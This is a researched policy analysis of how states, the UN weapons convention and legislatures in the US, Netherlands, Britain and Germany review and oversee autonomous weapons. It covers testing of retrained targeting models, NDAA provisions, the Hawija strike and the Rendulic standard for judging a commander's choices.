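| The commander lowers the weight from 13 to 10 | The system fires | A new review, unless the approved range included 10 |
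| The supplier retrains the model that recognises vehicles | Nobody knows until somebody tests it | New tests every time, and a legal review if they reveal a significant change |
| The drone adjusts its own model during a mission | The drone's behaviour may differ from one attack to the next | No such learning in the functions that select and attack targets |

Retraining is harder to judge than a changed weight because it can affect the system's behaviour anywhere. An update might halve the drone's mistakes overall but quadruple them in snow, so testers need many pictures of each condition. As a rule of thumb, if a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that it mistakes fewer than one lorry in a thousand for a launcher, they need about 3,000 pictures of lorries with no errors, and another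 3,000 of lorries in snow, also with no errors. They should also withhold some pictures from the supplier, who could otherwise retrain the model until it passed that particular test.

This kind of testing is almost meaningless for a weapon that learns while it fights, since each update produces a model that nobody has tested. Lundgren and Wood think that such a system almost certainly could not go through the testing and verification required before a military could permissibly field it. Under the slightly more lenient UN draft, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would still let a drone learn to fly better in wind. But if a drone learned to recognise launchers from its own attacks, what it classifies as a launcher could change while every mission parameter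 stayed the same, so the ban should also cover changes to recognition.

Technology can help enforce whatever rule a state picks. Blycha and colleagues propose tying the legal review to a registered version of the model and checking, at set times, that the weapon still carries that version. The system could lose its authority to act after an unauthorised learning update. The check would detect a change in the model, but someone would still have to test whether the change mattered.

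### The American senior review

Every American weapon needs a legal review. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy adds a senior review for certain autonomous weapons, which concerns policy as much as law. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

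The directive exempts several groups of systems:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects rather than people;
- supervised weapons that protect deployed drones or unmanned vessels in a similar way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming.

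The exemption for defensive weapons seems reasonable for incoming missiles, which have nobody aboard, but a crewed aircraft can be mistaken for a missile. In 2003, Patriot crews killed three allied airmen whose aircraft had been misidentified this way, and the exemption would probably cover a Patriot battery defending a base.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Like the Dutch clause that lets a commander write the ethical terms when time is short, the waiver removes a higher authority's check. The American version is safer in one respect because it still requires legal review. It would be safer still if each waiver expired after a fixed period and the three officials then had to complete the review they had skipped.

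The directive is more precise than the UN draft about changed weapons. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved. Under that standard, moving the drone from the desert to the valley could count as a substantial change even if the software stayed the same. But the officials approve a kind of mission, not each order, so they might well miss a threshold that was lowered for one night.

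All of this is department policy, which the executive can rewrite without congressional approval, although a congressional plan to write the review into law would change that. On 5 June 2026, a presidential order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. In November, Blycha and colleagues found no public evidence of an update, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one.

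Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than completely rewriting them. Even a small edit could matter, because the definitions determine which weapons the three officials review. If a new directive counted a drone as semi-autonomous whenever an officer had approved its target category before launch, the launcher-hunting drone would no longer need senior approval, although it would behave exactly as before.

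### A named officer in Australia

Australia's defence department published policy settings for AI in March 2026. As Blycha and colleagues describe them, the settings require each function that uses AI to have an identifiable Accountable Officer for its actions, outcomes and decisions. These officers can delegate authority down the chain of command, but the department must document every delegation and every transfer of accountability between officers. It must also be able to trace how the system's inputs led to its outputs.

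The controls in these settings come in layers, from legal and policy review, through the decision to deploy a system, to the decision to use it. The last two layers come closest to filling the gap that Article 36 leaves. When a commander sends the drone into the farming valley, that decision is itself a control, and an inquiry should be able to identify the officer accountable for it.

The weakness is that the Accountable Officer also chooses the control model, such as whether a person approves each attack or the person and the machine work as a team. An officer who is short of staff has a reason to choose the model that needs fewer people. Under the American procedure, officials who do not run the mission at least decide whether to approve the weapon. A state could combine the two by having a senior body approve the range of settings and a named officer answer for the choice within it.

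### British lawyers and a British definition

In the procedure that Britain's Ministry of Defence described in 2016, military lawyers from all three services conduct the legal reviews at the ministry's doctrine centre. Working there gives them some distance from the teams that buy the weapons and want quick approval.

Other states should be wary of defining autonomy as Britain did. In its 2017 doctrine, Britain reserved the term "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent, and declared that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that a political aim shaped this definition, since almost no machine at the time could meet it. Britain softened the definition in its 2022 doctrine.

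Article 36 requires a review of any new weapon, including a new missile interceptor, whether or not anybody calls it autonomous. Extra checks that apply only to "autonomous" weapons, such as the American senior review, are far easier to avoid because a weapon can be defined as non-autonomous.

### What the UN experts would require

States keep this much freedom because no treaty tells them what limits to put in a specification. The UN experts' draft of December 2025 comes closest to a list. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and sets out measures by which states should ensure it:

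- a person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command;
- people restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements;
- the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters by itself;
- people can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or disable itself;
- it operates inside a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

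The limit on the number of engagements controls the total harm, which a cap per attack does not. If each attack is expected to cause 0.4 deaths, a limit of three engagements would hold the expected total to 1.2. If "objects" excludes people, the last measure could rule out autonomous attacks on soldiers. The draft gives no figures, so a state could allow a drone to hunt for targets for a month across an entire province and still say that it had restricted duration and area.

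The draft also calls on states, before deployment and throughout a system's life, to conduct legal reviews, run realistic simulations, and guard against biased data and people's tendency to trust machines too much.

The experts changed the text before adopting it on 4 September 2026. The group's chair told delegates that the final version still covers human judgement, risk reduction and accountability. According to a United Nations transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The wording on legal reviews may have become stronger. The December draft used "should", but Turkey described the paragraph on reviews in its statement as using "must". Turkey's view, though, is that the change adds nothing to a state's existing obligations.

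By September, delegates were also using a different key phrase, "control and human judgment", whose word order no longer clearly requires *human* control. The United States had objected to the idea of human control in 2025. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, records the US argument that human control was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law. The American delegation also said that states understand such phrases differently, and wanted delegates to spell out existing legal duties and specific measures instead. It had a point about vagueness, since an engineer can learn more from a limit of three engagements than from "context-appropriate control", but specific measures protect civilians only if states have to follow them.

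### The November 2026 review conference

When the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November, the main dispute was whether they would have to do so. The UN General Assembly had already called on the parties, in resolution 80/57, to complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiations".

JURIST reported that a bloc of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the campaign for a binding protocol. Most participating governments agreed with them that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Halfway through the conference, its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure, but that figure measures something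 different and, according to JURIST, includes states that are merely open to a binding instrument. On 18 November, the ICRC's statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons, and had added in September that the weapons could reduce harm in war. Turkey had also opposed a binding instrument. Britain and China took less definite positions in the September preparations. Both welcomed the experts' report and wanted the work to continue within the convention, and neither called for a treaty in its statement.

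The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which favours a treaty, describes how the proposal became weaker during the last night. A "framework protocol" became a "protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 they were gone. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years and to decide on its legal force afterwards.

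Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the result. The Swiss view has some basis, since the parties have at least agreed to draft a text. But the draft will also need consensus, so a state that objected to the word "prohibitions" in November can still reject any prohibition in 2028. Until then, each state may decide how to review a specification, as long as the specification respects the law that already binds that state.

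### Allies with different limits

When states fight together, each state's decisions also affect its allies. NATO members differ in the treaties they have joined and in their national caveats. A liaison officer can usually explain a caveat to an ally in a sentence, but two autonomous systems will exchange targets without communicating caveats unless somebody has built in a way to do so.

When allied systems share a target and any one of them may act, the most permissive limits in the coalition tend to determine the outcome. Suppose two allied guns guard the same gate. One state gives a civilian death a weight of 13, so its system would raise the barrier. The other uses a weight of 10, so its system would fire. If both detect the car at once, the second state's gun fires, and the stricter state's weight has no effect.

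Sharing information has a similar effect. For example, one state's drone finds a launcher beside an inhabited barn and holds fire because the attack would exceed that state's cap of 0.5 expected deaths. It sends the position to an ally whose cap is 2, and the ally's drone attacks. Blycha and colleagues point out that each state is responsible for the conduct of its own forces. The first state did not fire, but it supplied the position when it knew, or could have known, that its own rules forbade the attack.

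The first state's sensors may also need a legal review. Sari warns in EJIL: Talk! that the experts' broad definition of September 2026 could bring them under Article 36, though it is unclear whether the experts intended this. On that reading, a state might have to review its radar as part of a weapon that belongs to someone else and whose settings it has never seen.

Blycha and colleagues would have the two states sign a machine-readable agreement that records each side's caveats. Software on both systems would check the same version before either acts. In the example, the first drone could attach its cap to the position it sends, and the second would have to respect it or ask a person. This works only if the more permissive ally agrees to be bound and both are willing to reveal limits they may regard as secret.

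The coalition could instead apply every member's limits to every shared attack. With caps of 0.5 and 2, the shared cap would be 0.5. The rule is simple for numerical caps, but other caveats can be harder to combine. If one state forbids the barrier because it would block ambulances and another forbids the gun because bystanders are near, the base has no way to stop the car. Neither government intended that result, and neither would have found it in its review, because each examined only its own system. Allies that plan to connect their weapons need to test them together with all the caveats loaded, and to agree before the mission which government gives way when limits conflict.

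## What can a legislature check, and with what powers?

Unlike most of the people who review a weapon before use, legislators do not work for the ministry that wants it, and the ministry depends on them for money. They can act before a weapon exists, between missions, and after a mission has gone wrong. The power they use determines how much they can learn about a specification or change in it.

| Power | What legislators can learn | What they can change |
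|---|---|---|
| Statute | Little directly, though officials often explain present practice when they argue against a bill | They can ban a use or name the official who must approve a limit |
| Budget | Whatever officials will explain to get their money | They can stop a weapon or hold back funds until officials meet a condition |
| Required reports | What the statute lists, and seldom more | Nothing directly |
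| Hearings | How officials defend a limit, and what they cannot answer | Nothing directly |
| Access to secret material | The actual caps, thresholds and weights | Nothing directly |
| Consent to deployments | The purpose, area and expected length of a mission | They can refuse, and sometimes attach conditions |

Legislators usually need several of these powers at once. Suppose an officer tells a committee that drones are hunting launchers with a required probability of only 90 percent. Staff with security clearances can confirm the figure, members can question the responsible official in a closed hearing, and legislators can withhold money in the next budget until the department raises the threshold or justifies it.

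The US Congress has all six powers, but its control over deployments is weak. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to end their involvement after 60 days unless Congress authorises it. Presidents have disputed that the deadline binds them. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has more control because it must approve armed deployments abroad. Each mandate sets the mission's area, duration and maximum number of troops, and could also permit or prohibit the use of autonomous weapons. But members can only accept or reject the mandate the government proposes, so the government would decide its terms.

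Congress uses its budget powers more confidently. Its main tool for military policy is the National Defense Authorization Act, which it passes every year. The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027, reproduced on the website Bill Sponsor, would let the Pentagon spend only 85 percent of the money for one development programme until the department's chief AI officer briefs the armed services committees. Another section would withhold 15 percent of the Air Force secretary's travel money until Congress receives a missile strategy required by the previous year's act. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the draft contains many such restrictions.

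Withholding money until an official delivers a document or briefing works well for obtaining it but less well for improving it, because even a poor one releases the money.

### What the Pentagon already has to report

Each of the last three defence acts dealt with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons or with the weapons it governs. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. This requirement matters more now that the president has ordered a rewrite. If the Pentagon has changed the directive without publishing the changes, the committees should know about them even though the public does not.

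The act for 2025 requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 added rules on waivers, which the Institute for Law & AI counts among that act's most notable AI provisions.

Members can learn from such reports which weapons officials have approved and which have skipped the senior review, but not what limits apply to those weapons. An entry for the launcher-hunting drone would read "approved" whether officials had capped expected civilian deaths at 0.1 or at 15. If the number of approved weapons rose from three to six, a committee might think the department had become more permissive, although all six might now have stricter limits than the first three had before.

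Congress could fix much of this by asking for different columns. For each weapon, the department could report the loosest cap and threshold that officials have approved, how often commanders asked to loosen a limit, and how often they were refused. It could also list predicted civilian deaths beside the deaths it later confirmed. These columns would have to be secret, but members could at least see whether the limits were loosening.

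### The Senate committee's rules of June 2026

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a much more ambitious text in the draft act for fiscal 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) described it as the committee's first attempt to regulate the field. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly. The Republican majority accepted the text into its own draft.

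The main requirements are these:

- Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".
- Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and stop it, with a fallback to manual control.
- The weapon must keep records of its target selection data and logic.
- The Pentagon's director of operational testing must check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
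- The department must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI or autonomous technology for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The text would also write the Pentagon's senior review into law. Officials would have to sort weapons and targeting software into two tiers by how much human judgement each needs, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

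Legislators can easily write and publish the nuclear ban because it contains no number, but it is narrow. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee left that ban out. A president could therefore personally decide to launch while relying on a target list that a machine had drawn up.

The text also bans autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but this leaves much more open to interpretation. If an officer approved a description of a launcher and a drone then spent a week destroying whatever matched it, the Pentagon could say that the officer's approval was the appropriate level, and the wording would not prove it wrong.

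Some of the wording the committee drew on has another weakness. Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), sets six requirements for a weapon's design. Three of them, on supervision, intervention and manual control, apply only "when appropriate given system design". A company that builds a drone with no radio link could argue that intervention is not appropriate for that design, in which case its engineers would have decided whether the requirement applied to them.

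The duty to keep records is more useful, because an investigator can do little without them. But the law should also require the records to name the limits in force and the person who set them. If a commander lowers the required probability from 99 to 90 percent an hour before launch, a record of target selection may show only that each vehicle scored above 90 percent. Kelly's bill comes closer, since it also requires records of what operators did.

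The repository has a similar gap. Kelly's version covers cases where a weapon picked a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if it never fired. That is a good rule, because a near miss can expose a fault before anyone dies. But if a commander caps deaths at 15 and the drone kills 14 people, it has stayed within its limit, and there may be no incident to report. Just Security makes a related criticism, that the bills are better designed to detect system failures than to show what happens to civilians.

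The testing rule depends on the testing director's office, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. If Congress adds the new duties and accepts the cut, the office will have to test more weapons with fewer staff.

### Who decides in the rival bills

Senators introduced several other bills in May and June. They agree on a good deal, but they give the important decisions to different people.

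| Bill | Who decides | Condition or check |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | The testing director certifies a weapon that will act without supervision | Independent testers must first try to jam and deceive it |
| Schiff | A named commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements | The commander is accountable under military and international law |
| Slotkin | The secretary of defense may waive the ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgement | There must be "extraordinary circumstances", and the weapon may not make more errors than human operators do |
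| Coons and Reed | The secretary may exempt a supervised weapon judged "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives | Congress must receive notice and not object |
| Gillibrand | Doubtful outputs go to a further human reviewer | The department may delay telling Congress about some uses for reasons of national security |

Kelly's testing director neither buys the weapon nor commands the mission, so the director has less reason than most officials to approve a bad weapon. However, the director certifies only the weapon, not the limits for a particular mission. The *HALO Act* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's bill in the U.S. Senate, makes a commander answer for the mission. That requirement would be easy to weaken, because "every launcher in this province until August" might count as a single class of engagements. The two rules would work better together than either would alone.

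In the House, Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* would require appropriate levels of "human command responsibility". It is easier to make an officer responsible for a system than to ensure that the officer exercises judgement over it. For example, a force could name a colonel as responsible for forty drones whose settings the colonel had never read.

*INS v. Chadha* (1983) limits the power to object in the Coons and Reed bill. The Supreme Court ruled that a single chamber of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision. A binding objection must pass both chambers and go to the president, whose own secretary wanted the exemption. If the president vetoed it, Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to override the veto. An informal objection might still work, since the committees that raise it also write the next defence act.

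Whether a weapon meets Senator Elissa Slotkin's condition depends on which errors the Pentagon counts. The drone in the earlier example recognises 95 percent of launchers and mistakes 2 percent of lorries for launchers. In a test with equal numbers of each, it labels 3.5 percent of the vehicles wrongly. In a valley with 5 launchers and 500 lorries, its error rate appears to improve to about 2 percent, but almost all of the errors are lorries labelled as launchers. A secretary could therefore truthfully certify a low error rate for a weapon that destroys about two lorries for every launcher.

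The committee kept Slotkin's ban but dropped the waiver. Just Security considers the resulting ban stronger, and as written it is. In practice, though, a secretary who can decide what "appropriate" means hardly needs a waiver, and a waiver at least leaves a document that Congress can ask to see.

How far these checks reach also depends on how a bill defines the weapons it covers. Kelly's bill covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets by themselves, as the Pentagon's directive does. Another bill before the U.S. Congress uses "identify, select, or engage". Because of the "or", a weapon that only identifies targets would also count, even if an officer approved every shot.

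### From the committee to a final text

The House version would require less. Congress would list topics for the Pentagon to cover in an updated directive, including human responsibility, testing and records, but would leave the department to write the rules. The bill would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents. It is broader in one respect, because the updated directive would also have to cover software that recommends or materially influences a use of force.

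The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, under a procedure that attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a member's vote about that member's view of autonomous drones. In the Senate, an attempt to open debate had failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, because it needed 60. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's.

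The Senate committee had written its version in closed session. Closed sessions may help members of different parties compromise, but citizens could not hear which senators wanted stronger limits or why others resisted.

Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Armed Services Committee released a negotiated text on 8 December. The first two titles of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include sections on test facilities, an alternative route for testing, and autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels. These headings do not show what happened to the Senate's rules on human judgement, records and nuclear launch, because both chambers had put their AI rules in later titles. Just Security had called it highly likely that at least some safeguards would become law.

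The June rules are proposals until a final act is in force. The most important thing to check when comparing them with the final act is whether the act imposes the requirements itself or, like the House version, directs the Pentagon to write them. Members had to vote on the whole package, which also contains a water resources act and a forestry act, so none could reject only the section on autonomous weapons.

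### The Dutch parliament and the strike on Hawija

A clear statute can also fail if legislators cannot find out what happened. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s attacked an Islamic State car-bomb workshop in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The explosives inside blew up, wrecking the surrounding district and killing at least 70 civilians.

Later that month, the defence minister told the Dutch parliament that, as far as the ministry knew, Dutch aircraft had not been involved in any civilian deaths. American officers had already told the ministry that there had probably been civilian casualties. For four years, the government would not say where or when its aircraft had bombed, citing security. In October 2019, the newspaper NRC and the broadcaster NOS revealed that the strike had been Dutch. Ank Bijleveld, by then defence minister, admitted that parliament had received incorrect information.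 She survived a vote of no confidence.

In January 2025, a commission led by former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager found that the ministry had failed to inform parliament properly and that the Dutch had relied heavily on American intelligence they could not check.

The Dutch parliament had formal powers of oversight. Under Article 100 of the constitution, the government must normally inform it before sending forces abroad to uphold the international legal order. Members could also ask questions, demand documents and dismiss a minister. But the answers came from the ministry, and a member who had never heard of Hawija could not ask about it. Journalists who spoke to people outside the ministry eventually made those powers useful.

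Hawija also shows why a parliament needs more than a copy of the limits. The standard method of estimating collateral damage excludes secondary explosions, so the expected harm was far below the real harm. If an autonomous aircraft had flown the same mission with a cap of 0.5 expected deaths, the strike might well have been within the cap. Members who had seen only the cap would have been reassured by how strict it was. They would have needed the estimate, the method behind it and a count of the dead to discover the problem.

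Autonomous weapons would make the dependence on an ally worse. A Dutch officer at the coalition's headquarters could veto a Dutch strike, but had to judge it from intelligence the Americans supplied. If an ally also supplied the model that recognises targets, the Dutch might be unable to check either the intelligence or the software that used it.

### Britain's weaker formal powers

The British Parliament has no legal right to approve military action. Governments have often sought a vote since the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and in 2013 the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against action in Syria. The government obeyed, although no law required it to. In 2018, another government bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites without first seeking a vote.

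British committees do better at examining general policy. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems, after hearing from soldiers, lawyers and engineers. Among other things, it asked the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. The committee had made the ministry explain its policy in public, which had some value, but it could not make the ministry change that policy.

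Britain relies mainly on the Intelligence and Security Committee to check secret material. This small group from both houses has a legal right to examine the intelligence agencies' work, but ordinary military operations are mostly outside its remit. The Commons Defence Committee covers the armed forces but depends more on what the ministry chooses to share. Both committees could therefore miss a specification for a drone strike, because it may be outside the first committee's remit and the ministry may not share it with the second.

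### Secrecy, expertise and party loyalty

Governments have good reasons to hide some numbers, such as the cap on civilian deaths, but they also hide much else, including which systems their militaries use. According to Just Security, the public learned from a journalist's book that American forces had used the Maven targeting system since at least 2019. It learned from a Pentagon official's declaration in a lawsuit that a version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to work behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Some members of Congress presumably knew earlier but could not tell their voters.

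That restriction also weakens the members who do have access. A senator who reads a secret specification and thinks a cap of 15 is indefensible cannot show it to an outside engineer or explain the objection to the public. The senator is allowed to say little more than that the briefing was troubling, and the department can easily ignore that.

Even with full access, members may lack the expertise to understand what they are shown. Just Security reports that an early version of Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. A member who received only the 60 percent figure would need to know to ask how weather affects accuracy. Officials sometimes omit such details without intending to hide them, because they may not know which ones matter either.

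The number of attacks also makes review difficult. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, or about 425 a day. A committee analyst who spent ten minutes on each target would need more than a year of eight-hour working days to review them all.

Party loyalty affects whether legislators want to investigate. In a parliamentary system, the majority keeps the government in office, so a serious inquiry can damage the careers of the members who vote for it. American parties can also protect their own president. Yet the Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted rules that Democrats had mostly written, even while the administration was removing restrictions on military AI. Legislators may find it easier to support limits on future weapons than to investigate a strike that their own side ordered.

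Germany reduces this last problem by letting a quarter of the members of the Bundestag's defence committee force a formal inquiry, even if the majority objects. The majority still dominates the final report.

### Staff, inspectors and sealed numbers

The cheapest improvement would be for the legislature to hire a few engineers with security clearances. They could simulate the same attacks under two caps and show members, for example, that raising the cap from 0.5 to 2 would let the system strike a launcher beside an inhabited barn.

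Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, now does some technical work and could take on this task. Its analysts would need access to the specifications themselves, because summaries from the department would leave them in the same position as the Dutch parliament.

An independent inspector could review missions after they happen. The Pentagon already has an inspector general, but the president dismissed the person in that post in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. An inspector appointed by the legislature would be better protected from dismissal by the president. Germany's Bundestag elects a parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, who can visit units without notice and ask the defense ministry for files. In the United States, such an officer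 could probably investigate and report but not give orders, because the Constitution gives the job of carrying out the law to the executive branch.

The inspector could examine a random sample instead of all 17,000 attacks. If a sample of 300 contained no breach, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that the true breach rate was below about 1 percent. That could still mean as many as 170 unlawful or unauthorised attacks, so serious incidents would need separate examination. The inspector, not the department, must choose the sample. It should also include attacks that caused no reported incident, or it would miss cases where the system stayed within a bad limit.

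*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, recommends a similar combination. States would disclose more about how they test and legally evaluate military AI, while protecting operational details, and would keep records that outsiders could review. Kelly's bill would likewise put the testing standards on a public website, unclassified as far as possible, and give the committees classified briefings on incidents twice a year.

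A government could also prove later that it had not altered a secret number. Before a mission, it would add a long random number to the specification, put the whole file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and publish only the code. If somebody afterwards changed the cap from 2 to 0.5, the file would no longer produce the published code. Without the random number, an enemy who had guessed the rest of the specification could find the cap by trying every plausible value until one produced that code.

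This would protect the record but would not show that the weapon carried that file. To show that, the weapon would have to recalculate the code at launch and log it so the inspector could compare it with the published one. If a commander changed a limit during the mission, the log would have to record a new code, the time and the commander's name.

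## How should a commander's urgent choice be judged afterwards?

A sealed record can prove which limits a weapon carried, but someone still has to decide whether the commander was right to choose them. Elands and colleagues propose that the legislature evaluate the commander's choices after urgent missions. They do not explain what the legislature should compare those choices with.

Suppose a commander with an hour to prepare gives a civilian death a weight of 10 at the gate, and the system fires at a car and kills three bystanders. To evaluate the commander's choice, the legislature would need a record of what the commander knew, a standard, a reviewer, a deadline and a consequence. The standard is the hardest to supply, because the commander set the weight but left the decision to fire to the system.

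### The Rendulic rule

Courts already have a standard for decisions made under pressure in war, which is to judge them by how the situation appeared to the person deciding. In late 1944 General Lothar Rendulic's army retreated into northern Norway, burned down houses across two counties and forced the inhabitants to leave. Rendulic said he had feared a Soviet advance, which never came. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charges for this destruction. The judges considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" and found his decision might have been mistaken but was not criminal.

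Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, and it protects commanders from being judged with hindsight. But today a commander's belief must have been reasonable as well as honest, according to the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023), which summarises a book by historians, lawyers and ethicists. A commander who could have checked a report and did not bother therefore cannot rely on having believed it.

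Rendulic's case supports that second condition. The historians found that he thought some destruction necessary but probably never believed that the army had to destroy the whole region. The idea of destroying all of it seems to have come from Josef Terboven, the Nazi commissioner for Norway, and Hitler turned it into an order. The prosecutors did not ask why Rendulic had failed to adjust the destruction to the threat in each area, and the judges largely took him at his word. A legislature that relied on an officer's later account of an urgent mission could make the same mistake, so a figure the officer wrote down beforehand is better evidence than testimony.

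### When the commander decides before the facts arrive

A pilot who bombs a barn sees the target and decides within the same few minutes, but a commander using an autonomous weapon may decide hours before its sensors observe the target. Suppose a commander sets a drone's limits at six in the evening, reasonably believing that a barn is empty. At two in the morning, the drone's infrared camera detects nine warm shapes inside, the software classifies them as cattle, and the drone attacks a launcher next to the barn.

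A pilot who had seen that picture would have to explain the decision to fire. The commander never saw it, and nobody can put the drone on trial. If reviewers consider only what the commander knew about the barn at six o'clock, they can't use the picture, the most important evidence in the case, to hold anyone responsible.

The Lieber Institute leaves open what it means for information to be "available" when the decision-maker may not be human. A sensible answer is to judge the commander on what they knew at six o'clock and what they could have learned by then about the software. If the commander had time to read a test report showing that the camera confuses sleeping people with cattle, the mistake was not reasonable. The commander also remains responsible for watching the mission where possible. An officer who had the picture on a screen at two o'clock and ignored it made a new decision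 then.

Repeated use also affects what a commander can claim not to have expected. In the example at the gate, each shot has a 0.2 chance of killing the bystanders, so after one shot the commander can truthfully say that their deaths were unlikely. But if the same weight leads the system to fire at ten cars in similar conditions, the chance that at least one shot kills bystanders is

*1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89*

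When the commander wrote the weight for that campaign, some deaths were almost certain, so the commander cannot call them a surprise. The weight may still have been lawful, since the shots may have saved many other people. Reviewers should therefore judge a weight by all the situations it was likely to govern, including those in which nobody died.

### Reasonableness, compliance and reuse

"Evaluating the commander's choice" could mean at least three different things, and each calls for different evidence.

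| Question | Evidence that counts | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Was the specification reasonable when the commander wrote it? | What the commander knew or could have found out by then | Training, discipline or referral to a prosecutor |
| Did the system follow the specification? | Everything, including logs and later tests | Repairs, or a claim against the supplier |
| Should anyone use the specification again? | Everything, including the number of dead | Approval, changes or withdrawal |

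The answers can easily differ. If a commander reasonably trusted a map that marked an inhabited barn as a store, and the drone obeyed every limit, the commander was not culpable and the system worked. But nobody should use the same limits with that map again. Another commander might accept 15 expected deaths to destroy one fuel lorry and, by luck, kill nobody. That limit is still unreasonable, and the next officer who copies it may kill 15 people.

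It is unfair to use hindsight to blame a commander, but it is the best evidence for deciding whether to use the same limit again. This is a good reason to consider blame and reuse in separate proceedings. In a single hearing, officers who feared punishment would have a reason to defend a limit that they privately thought the force should abandon.

### The airstrike near Kunduz

In the best-documented example of such a review, no machine chose the target. On 3 September 2009 insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers and killed one of the drivers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German base, and the insurgents called in villagers to siphon off the fuel. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) gives the timeline of that night.

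An informant told the base about the hijacking at about 8 p.m. Shortly after midnight, a surveillance aircraft found the tankers with many people around them. The informant said that everyone there was an insurgent. The base commander, whom the judgment calls Colonel K., had his staff call the informant at least seven times to check. The answers agreed, but they all came from the same source.

The surveillance aircraft then ran low on fuel. Headquarters would replace it only if troops were in contact with the enemy. None were, but at about 1 a.m. Colonel K. declared that they were, and two American F-15s arrived ten minutes later. Their pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd, but Colonel K. refused. He also rejected the heavier bombs the pilots recommended, and at 1:49 a.m. the aircraft dropped two 500-pound bombs on his order.

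Nobody has established how many people died. An Afghan government commission counted 99 dead, including 30 civilians, while the UN mission in Afghanistan counted 74 dead civilians. Die Linke, a left-wing party in the German parliament, gave a figure of 113 civilians killed, citing interviews in the villages. Two of the dead were the sons of Abdul Hanan, aged 12 and 8.

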